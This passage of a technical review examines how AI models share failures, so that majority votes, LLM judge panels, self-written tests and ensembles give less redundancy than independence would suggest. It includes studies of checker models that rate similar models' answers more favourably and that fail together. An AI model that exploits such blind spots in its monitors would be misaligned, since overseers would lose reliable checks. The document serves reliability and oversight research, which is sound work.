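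Programs from different agent systems also failed on the same inputs. In 210 pairs, both programs failed at least once. In 121 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of the 121 consisted of programs from different agent systems.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the overlap to two of the 15 conditions. Both require finding the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. This part of the specification was hard rather than ambiguous. Two other conditions were ambiguous because they allowed two ways of measuring an angle. These are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers in borderline cases, because the program must treat nearly equal numbers as equal.

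The researchers then tried every group of three programs, 17,296 in all. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a majority vote, and 11,844 groups had no failures. The researchers call this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages make voting look better than it was for most programs. The worst program had more than half of all the failures. Without it, the mean for a single program would have been about 173 failures, so most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. The 5,452 groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, roughly as many as an ordinary faulty program. Voting removed every observed failure unless two of the three programs shared the same mistake, in which case it made almost no difference.

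### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

Both of those experiments used a single task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then measured the benefit of majority voting among the rest.

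A vote can do badly because its members are weak or because they fail together. To separate these, the researchers defined *redundancy effectiveness*, the share of the gain expected under independence that voting actually delivers:

$$\text{redundancy effectiveness} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}} - R_{\text{single}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{single}}$ is the average reliability of the individual programs, $R_{\text{vote}}$ is the reliability of their majority vote, and $R_{\text{independent}}$ is the reliability the vote would have if the programs failed independently at their measured rates. A program or a vote counts as correct on a problem only if it passes every test. A value of 1 means that the vote is as reliable as it would be with independent failures, and 0 means that it is no more reliable than the average program.

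Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Redundancy effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five. If the programs had failed independently, a vote of five would therefore have had a reliability of about 0.95.

The choice of model mattered most. When every program came from the same model, effectiveness fell to 0.27 with three programs and 0.24 with five. Writing every program in the same language reduced it only to 0.37, and using the same style of prompt hardly changed it. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

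Even so, no combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, while the strongest mixed pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97. A designer who has one clearly better model may lose reliability by giving weaker models a vote.

Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Their overlap score, which is 0 when failures are independent, was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. But the score grows with the number of tests even if phi stays the same, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. The extra tests alone would have raised the score to about 3.0, so the evidence that edge cases increase correlation is weaker than the scores suggest.

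None of the twelve models was among the largest frontier models of 2026. Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, which suggests that mixing models may work better as they improve. But repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

### Two agents that share a model

On the contest problems, programs from the same model shared more failures, but AI stacks often include agents that do other work. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested pairs of agents on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code scored the results, so a language model's judgment couldn't have caused the correlation between failures. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, and only the second agent's model changed. Each row of the table covers 6,000 tasks.

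| Second agent's model | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail, as a share of tasks where either fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, the same model | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B, same vendor | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B, different vendor | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.5% | 107 |

In the first row, the first agent failed on 39.4% of tasks. If the two agents had failed independently, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both actually failed on 36.3%. A second copy of the same model therefore rarely succeeded where the first had failed.

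Changing the model reduced the overlap in failures, but they were still far from independent. With models from different vendors, both agents failed on 33.1% of tasks, compared with the 14.0% expected under the product rule for independent failures.

The share in the fourth column makes a different vendor look worse because Ministral 8B was a weaker model that often failed alone, which lowers that share. The odds ratio is a better guide because it is less sensitive to how often each agent fails. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds when the first has succeeded, so it equals 1 if the failures are independent. The difference between 131 and 107 could be due to chance, so changing the vendor as well as the model gave no clear further benefit. The experiment tested only one model of each kind, so it can't show that vendors never matter.

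A more serious problem is that the second agent received the first agent's output, so it may have inherited some of its errors. The researchers checked this with a smaller experiment in which three agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's answers. Two agents running Mistral Small both failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Inherited errors therefore can't explain most of the overlap in failures.

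The experiment doesn't show why a different model helped. The replacement models differed from Mistral Small in both ability and training, and the researchers had no pair matched for ability. They also kept the randomness of the models' answers low, which probably made two copies of one model behave more alike than they would with more randomness.

### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

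Many coding agents write both a program and the tests meant as a redundant layer. Knight and Leveson had already doubted that tests provide this redundancy when humans write the programs. They cited an experiment in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures, and suggested that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

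In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five language models and asked each model to write tests for its own programs. A test counted as catching the fault only if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed. The tests caught about 25% of the faults when the model saw only the task description, and about 14% when it wrote them later in the same conversation as the faulty program.

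The disadvantage likely came from the answers that the tests expected. Models that had seen the faulty program often wrote a test that triggered the fault but expected the wrong answer, so the test could not expose the fault. The number of tests and the amount of code they ran didn't explain the disadvantage, and asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't remove it.

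*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gives similar evidence. When models wrote tests from faulty code, only 2.98% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Many of the others treated the faulty behaviour as correct.

Konstantinou and colleagues selected the faults that were hardest to detect, so these low figures don't measure how often tests miss faults in ordinary use. They also didn't compare the results with those of tests written by a different model. Their experiment still shows that letting the tester see the code makes the two layers less independent, even when the same model does both jobs.

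Sion and April (2026) compared different models in *Who Verifies the Builder?* Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web-style services and wrote tests for them. The researchers ran the tests on versions containing 46 planted faults. Claude's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. A second copy of Claude, which had not seen the first one's conversation, caught 95.4%, while GPT-5.5 in the same role caught 85.1%.

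The builder had often written correct code without testing it. For example, a payment service uses an identifier to recognize a repeated request and avoid charging twice. Claude correctly tied this identifier to the user, but its tests never checked that, so they missed a planted fault that tied it to a single login session.

The result suggests that a fresh start helps more than a different model, but it doesn't show how well a model can check its own mistakes. Claude's programs contained no faults that the researchers' tests could find, so every fault in the comparison was planted. The second copy also did more work, including writing extra tests after seeing altered programs that its earlier tests had missed. GPT-5.5 had the same opportunity, but with only one pair of models, the effect of a different maker can't be separated from a difference in testing ability. A better experiment would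 have several models write tests for real mistakes, both their own and one another's.

### What one set of inputs can't reveal

Most of these experiments draw all their inputs from one fixed source, so the joint failure rates they report apply only to that mix.

A different mix of inputs could make votes fail much more often. The coding agents' circle mistake caused about 419 failures in a million random inputs. If a new radar produced more long, flat triangles, so that one input in a hundred triggered the mistake, any vote in which two of the three programs shared it would fail about 24 times as often.

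Programs that rarely fail on the same inputs in one set of tests can still share a mistake that makes them fail together in another. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 partly correct programs by hand. In one problem, 34 of them failed in 16 different patterns, yet most contained the same mistake. The problem required judging how values were connected on a grid, but these programs relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the layout.

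A group of three programs that never fails on a million random inputs could still have a failure rate of up to about three in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level. Knight and Leveson compare this kind of evidence with the standard for critical aircraft systems, which is no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

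The experiments also check every program against one specification or reference answer. If it is wrong, they can't detect the failures it causes in all the programs.

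## Comparisons of errors across language models

Public leaderboards record how hundreds of language models answered the same questions, so researchers can measure, without running the models, how often those from different makers fail together. These records cover far more models than the experiments with programs and agents did. However, most of the questions are multiple choice, and every comparison depends on the answer key being right.

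### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used answers from two leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

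HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so two models that erred at random would choose the same wrong option one time in three. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options. The chance rate there is 12.7%, but the average pair matched 42.3% of the time.

Phi measures how much two models tend to fail on the same questions, while this agreement rate measures how often they give the same wrong answer when both fail. Suppose the imaginary hospital puts each question to two models and calls a pharmacist whenever they name different doses. If both models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, then 3% of questions produce a wrong dose without a call to the pharmacist.

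Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement rate when the others stay fixed. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5. On HELM, where many models are proprietary and the architecture is often unknown, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while higher accuracy added about 13.5.

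Choosing models from different companies and with different architectures therefore removes only a small part of the overlap in errors. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy that shared neither a company nor an architecture still gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both missed, three times the chance rate. The most surprising pair on HELM was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, since the researchers knew of no public link between them. They gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, so a designer who used both for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

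Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a single measure of similarity that would not rise just because two models are both good. Their measure, CAPA, compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the models give the same answer if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The term $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models that have the same accuracies as the real pair and spread their wrong answers evenly. Suppose two models each score 80% on four-option questions. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and they would share a wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$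 is 0.653. If the two models instead agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks tested.

This result is compatible with that of Nogueira and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. They found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models on contest problems, but they counted failed tests and ignored what the wrong programs produced. Strong models could fail together less often but give the same wrong answer more often when they do.

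The overlap also makes a model less reliable at checking other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

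### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured phi directly for a panel of nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The judges' error rates ran from 28% to 36%, and the mean phi across the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391.

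To see what this does to a vote, consider the share of judges who are wrong on an item. With $k$ judges, the same variance $\sigma^2$ for each judge's failure indicator and the same phi for every pair, the variance of that share is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\phi\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\phi\right]$$

For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

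$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

As $k$ grows, this number approaches $1/\phi$, so a panel with this phi is worth at most about 2.6 independent votes, however many judges it has.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli used a simulation to estimate what it would have scored if the judges' errors were independent. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed and, within each group, measured how often each judge confused each label with each of the others. The simulation then drew the nine votes independently, 10,000 times per item. The simulated panel scored about 94%, so correlation lowered the real panel's accuracy by about 22 percentage points. The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

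The stable methods that Kohli tried for combining the judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they used the correct answers to set each judge's weight. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean phi to 0.456.

The effective number describes how steady a vote is, but it is a poor guide to how often all the judges are wrong at once. Two independent judges with the panel's average error rate would both be wrong on about 10.5% of items. The nine real judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items. That is better than two independent judges but far worse than nine, who would all be wrong on about one item in 25,000.

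A designer can use this by having a person review every item on which the judges disagree. On Kohli's data, that would be 681 of the 1,000 items. The judges were unanimous on the other 319, but they were all wrong on 29 of them.

### Reading inside the models, and mixing families

Two models might give the same wrong answer while holding different information internally. If so, reading that information directly could restore some independence. Gorbett and colleagues tested this idea on 15 open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict whether a claim is true. They compared pairs of probes with pairs of text answers, after adjusting the text answers so that both methods accepted the same share of claims.

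Both members of a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when the researchers used text answers, and 9.1% when they used probes. By the identity for two layers, most of this improvement came from the product of the two error rates, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Phi was 0.25 for the text answers and 0.28 for the probes. The probes were therefore more accurate but no more independent, and they were more accurate partly because they learned from labelled claims, while the text answers did not.

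Mixing model families lowers phi only slightly. The table compares pairs from the same family with pairs from different ones. The first row comes from Kohli's judges and the last from Gorbett and colleagues' probes. The two middle rows come from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Models compared | phi, same family | phi, different families |
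|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 15 models, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 15 models, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 15 open-weight models, probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In each of the three most correlated pairs of judges on Kohli's panel, the two models came from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (phi = 0.60). Keeping only the best judge from each family gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 expected from seven judges with the panel's average phi.

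Even the larger drop in the last row hardly changed the joint failure rate. Both probes in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims within model families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so using different families made no clear difference. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Designers should therefore test the specific pair they plan to use on relevant cases, because the joint failure rate is hard to predict from who made the models.

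### Catching shared errors without an answer key

Measuring whether two models make the same errors usually requires correct answers, which are rarely available for a system in use. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this requirement by using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, and this shared error can be detected without knowing which claim is false.

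The share of claim pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the joint failure rate for false claims:

$$P(\text{both models accept both claims}) \le P(\text{both models accept the false claim})$$

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, they also both accept the true claim. The real joint failure rate is 10%, and the bound shows without labels that it is at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the models share no contradiction.

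The researchers prove that no better lower bound can be derived from the models' verdicts alone without assuming which claims are true. The quality of the bound depends heavily on the models. After correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the bound accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text answers and 5% to 77% of those in probes, depending on the dataset. A model trained to be consistent contradicts itself less, so the bound can approach zero while the models still share many errors.

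This limits the bound's use after a shift. If the hospital's two checks both rely on an outdated table, they will accept "the maximum is 500 mg" and reject "the maximum is 250 mg". Because their answers are consistent, the bound does not detect the error.

### Faulty questions and hard questions

Some shared errors come from faulty test questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) looked at 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. All 37 models chose the same "wrong" option on one question, and 36 of them did on six others. Six of these seven questions were faulty, because the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

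When nearly all models choose the same answer and the key disagrees, this is thus better evidence that the question is bad than that the models share a misconception. But Bradley calls these cases exceptional, and they are too few to explain the general pattern. Every pair of models had at least 994 errors in common. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, and on most of these their answers were split among several wrong options.

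Other results also suggest that the models really do share errors. Phi was still 0.28 for text answers on the cleanest dataset that Gorbett and colleagues used, which contained curated statements with almost no labelling mistakes. The nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of Kohli's human annotators agreed.

However, faulty questions could exaggerate the trend with capability. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions in a test. Those questions make up at most a twentieth of the errors of a model that misses 40% of the test, but they can make up a quarter of the errors of a model that misses 8%. Two good models will also tend to give the same correct answer to each of these questions, which then counts as a shared error. The share of bad questions may be larger than 2% in some tests. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing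 Evaluation Runs* (2026) flagged 8.9% of the questions in a benchmark for models that read images, because every usable answer from three models agreed on an option that the key marked wrong. The flagged questions still need checking, since the three models might share a mistake.

A flawed answer key can also hide shared errors. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people or models who build the reference answers share the judges' biases, the estimate of shared error will be wrong without any sign of it. Kohli avoided a newer benchmark because language models had supplied part of its answer key.

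Difficulty is a harder confound to control for. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, which kept the effect of difficulty and removed any other link between the judges. The mean phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the 22-point gap when items were split into three difficulty groups, and 13.5% when they were split into ten. Goel and colleagues also found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Yang, by contrast, attributed about a third to three-fifths of the correlation between judges to difficulty.

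These estimates partly disagree because they define "difficulty" differently. Kohli measured how hard an item is for people, whereas Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function, applied here, is the chance that a randomly chosen model fails. A dosing question that many websites answer wrongly may be easy for a pharmacist and hard for almost every language model. Under the second definition, shared training text would be one reason some questions are more difficult than others, so text and difficulty would not be separate explanations for a joint failure. The distinction matters more when choosing a second layer, because a pharmacist may catch an error that another model would miss.

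Multiple-choice tests introduce smaller distortions too. A chance rate of one in three assumes that all three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which they rarely are. Models may also favour certain letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found such a preference across 24 models, but the result depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

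Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for tempting options by estimating each option's appeal from the other models in their set of 38, then looking for agreement beyond what that appeal would explain. This baseline is stricter, but it also excludes agreement caused by misconceptions that all the models share.

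### Why models share mistakes

Researchers usually suggest four causes of shared errors: models learn from much of the same text, some learn from other models' outputs (distillation), most have similar architectures, and developers tune them in similar ways. Few studies can separate the effects of these causes.

The most popular explanation for shared errors is that the models learned from the same text, and the evidence for it is suggestive. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems. Bias in their shared training text could produce this pattern, but so could other causes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were all wrong on six of 198 graduate-level science questions. In one, they gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave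 it per gram, and the paper attributes this to a convention that all four had learned. That question comes close to being faulty, though, and models could also have picked up a convention from one another.

Similar caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The paper lists overlapping training text, similar tuning and similar architecture as possible causes but doesn't test them. Some of the correlation would appear even without these causes, because an event that surprises every forecaster pushes all their errors in the same direction.

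*ErrOPD* (2026) tested distillation in a controlled experiment. A teacher model learned to make a planted mistake, cutting a list short after the seventh item, in 2.25% of its answers. The researchers then trained student models to imitate the teacher. When training penalized students for giving too little probability to anything the teacher did, they made the mistake about two-thirds as often as the teacher. When it instead penalized them for doing things the teacher rarely did, the mistake never appeared in 6,400 answers. Distillation can therefore pass on even a rare mistake, depending on the training method. The experiment can't show how much of the overlap in errors between commercial models comes from distillation.

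Models can make the same errors without sharing an architecture. Goel and colleagues found that using Mamba models, which have a different design from the transformers behind most language models, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. The regression by Kim and colleagues does show a clear effect of architecture, but models with the same base architecture often also share training data or starting weights. The evidence on tuning is weaker. The trend towards more similar mistakes was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, which is consistent with tuning contributing to the trend but doesn't establish that it does.

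*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of judge and found that they also tended to err on the same cases. The researchers list several possible explanations, including shared training and unstated grading conventions, but acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between them. That would require training models that differ in only one respect, such as their training text.

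A designer can get some benefit from choosing diverse models without knowing what causes their shared errors. Tieman and Markou compared models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts together, because texts with common structure should take up less space as a pair. Models whose answers had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the association was modest. Groups of five models chosen for this diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

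### Results on newer models

Many of the models in these comparisons are old. Kim et al. and Goel et al. used models from 2024 or earlier, and Kohli's panel included GPT-4o. Studies from the second half of 2026 find much the same overlap. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that confident mistakes recurred across providers more often than chance would predict, in a check that included Claude Opus 4.7. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different small models' errors in estimating quantities had a correlation of 0.59. By the formula for effective votes, 30 such estimates are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

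In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting could not identify which one. Joint failures on the hardest questions had different causes. Some questions depended on a document the models did not have, one depended on a court ruling issued after their training, and one contained an error.

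Chen's larger test covered 67 models from 21 makers, with GPT-5.5 among the models. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17, or 5.2%. Li's constructed example showed that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a larger group fails together, and Chen measured how inaccurate predictions based on them can be in practice. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted that all 67 language models would fail on 2.1% of the problems. Using each pair's own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

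Chen explains the excess with a simple mixture. Suppose a share $\pi$ of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each of $m$ models fails independently with probability $\alpha$. The joint failure rate is then

$$\pi + (1-\pi)\alpha^m$$

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. If every model fails on the same 5% of questions, the joint failure rate stays at 5% or above.

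The 5.2% figure may be too high. A program graded the answers by matching them to a key, and Chen notes that such grading is sensitive to how the program extracts an answer. If the models gave a correct answer in a form the program didn't expect, it could mark all 67 wrong. The best model scored only 83.6%, which is low for 2026 and makes some grading errors plausible.

The format of the question also mattered. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Guessing explains much of this, since even 20 models choosing at random among four options would all miss only 0.3% of the time. When Chen asked 79 of the questions again without the options, all the models failed on the same ten (12.7%). Language models graded these free-text answers, so some grading errors are possible here too. A nurse who types a question into the hospital's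 assistant doesn't give it answer options, so a multiple-choice test could badly underestimate how often all its models would fail together.

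## Tests that change the inputs for several trained models

Leaderboards like those Kim and colleagues used keep the questions fixed, so they can't show how shared errors change when the inputs change. To test this, researchers train several models separately, apply a known shift to the inputs, and compare the models' failures before and after. If the joint failure rate rises far more than the product rule predicts, the models are losing accuracy on the same cases.

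Researchers shift the inputs in one of two ways. Some alter existing test cases, for example by adding fog to photographs, so they can compare results on the same case before and after the change. Others collect new cases from another hospital, a later year or an unfamiliar topic, which is more realistic but changes many things at once. Most of the main experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used image classifiers that are small by today's standards. These studies rarely report phi, but readers can often use the other reported numbers to set limits on the joint failure rate.

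### Accuracy and agreement on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on one set of images, tested each model on new images from the same source and on shifted images, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They tested more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to much older methods such as logistic regression.

For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line after the researchers rescaled both axes to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. For 1,060 classifiers of small photographs, the line explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. For 162 classifiers of satellite images, trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018, it explained 98.4%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it only along the line.

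This is discouraging for a designer who hopes that a second model will succeed where the first fails. But two models can lose the same amount of accuracy on different images, so the line alone doesn't show whether they fail together.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared 66 models image by image on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which the models had been trained. In every pair of models, fewer than 9% of the photographs were ones that the less accurate model got right and the more accurate model got wrong. They prove that if better models get nearly everything right that worse models do, and the shift in the inputs isn't too large, the models' accuracies before and after the shift must lie close to a line.

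Mania and Sra's measurements also limit how much of the lost accuracy can come from photographs that only one of two models gets wrong. They report that ImageNet models are both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than independence predicts. For two models that are each right 75% of the time, this means both fail on 18.75% of photographs and each fails alone on 6.25%, a phi of 0.67. On a second test set, which other researchers collected by imitating the original procedure, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. If both models lose 12 points, then by Mania and Sra's figures each can fail alone on at most about 10.2% of photographs. Both must then fail on at least 26.8%, so at least two-thirds of the lost accuracy comes from photographs that both models get wrong.

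Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a similar pattern in how often two neural networks give the same answer, right or wrong. Agreement before the shift predicted agreement after it, and where the networks' accuracies before and after the shift lay on a line, their agreement rates lay on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so they could use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled shifted images. Where these linear relationships held, their estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average.

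Agreement also gives a lower limit on joint failures. If exactly one of two models is wrong about an image, they must disagree about it. So for two models that each have error rate $e$ and agree on a share $g$ of images,

$$\text{joint failure rate} \ge e - \frac{1-g}{2}$$

Networks that share a design and training data, and differ only in their random starting point, often have an agreement rate close to their accuracy. Two such networks might each be 95% accurate and agree on 95% of the original small photographs. On one new test set, their accuracy would fall to about 88% and their agreement to about 89%, according to the lines that Baek and colleagues fitted. Both networks would then fail together on at least 2.5% of the original set and at least 6.4% of the new one, while the product rule for independent failures gives 0.25% and 1.5%.

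The pattern later appeared in language models too. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested models that were first trained on different collections of text and then trained further to answer questions. They still fell on the same line, for both accuracy and agreement. The researchers suspect that the text collections were more alike than the training data of different image models, which can fall on different lines.

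The most important exception is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, where the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Some pairs of models could therefore provide real redundancy, but nobody could have used scores from the familiar hospitals to identify the models that did well at the new one.

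### Ensembles under shift

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, usually by averaging the probabilities they give to each label. Averaging corrects mistakes that only a few members make, so an ensemble should do especially well on changed inputs if its members start failing on different cases.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on photographs distorted in 80 ways (16 types of distortion at five strengths). Every method became less accurate as the distortion worsened. Ensembles of ten separately trained networks remained the most accurate, and under strong distortion their stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely than the other methods' did. Larger ensembles did better, although five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters (the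 units that detect patterns in an image) did no better than ordinary ones under medium or strong distortion.

An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members before the shift, so the line already predicts that it will be more accurate afterwards. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared ensembles with single models that were equally accurate on the original images. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single models. Ensembles that mixed different network designs did no better, even though the researchers had matched the members for accuracy.

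These results are compatible. An ensemble is a good way to improve accuracy, and some of that gain survives a shift, but Abe and colleagues found that having several models gave no extra protection against the shift. They compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network that performed about equally well. Both improved on a single small network for mostly the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original images and 0.76 on the shifted ones.

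Designers sometimes use disagreement among the models in an ensemble to detect unfamiliar inputs. The models disagreed more on shifted images, but each model also became less certain on its own. Among images with the same average uncertainty across models, disagreement was almost the same before and after the shift.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of ensemble members matters. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (2020) selected members using one set of distorted images, tested them on other distortions, and reported that this was highly effective. This method requires someone to guess roughly what kind of shift will come.

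Training data may affect whether models make the same errors more than network design does. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared which images different models got wrong across five test sets. Two networks with different designs, trained on the same images, made more similar errors than two copies of one design trained on different images. The researchers suggest that the training images contain shortcuts, cues that predict the right label there but may not elsewhere, and that any sufficiently flexible model will find them.

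### How separate training runs learn the same shortcut

Suppose the imaginary hospital trains two models to label drafts as dangerous or safe, using records in which half the drafts are dangerous. Most of the dangerous drafts give the dose in grams and most of the safe ones in milligrams, so the unit alone gives the right label 95% of the time. Reading the unit is much easier than working out whether a dose suits a patient, so both models learn to rely on the unit, even though their training started from different random numbers and they exchanged no information.

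Then the hospital changes its templates, and the unit is no longer related to danger. The cue is now right only 50% of the time, and both models are wrong about the same half of the drafts.

Real models also make mistakes that don't come from the cue, so in the second row of the table, each model departs from the cue on a random 5% of drafts, independently of the other. In the third row, the second model uses a different cue that is also 95% reliable and isn't affected by the new templates, and its errors are independent of the first model's.

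| | Both wrong before | Both wrong after | phi before | phi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cue | 5% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Same cue, plus separate mistakes | 4.8% | 45.3% | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Different cues, one of which breaks | 0.25% | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |

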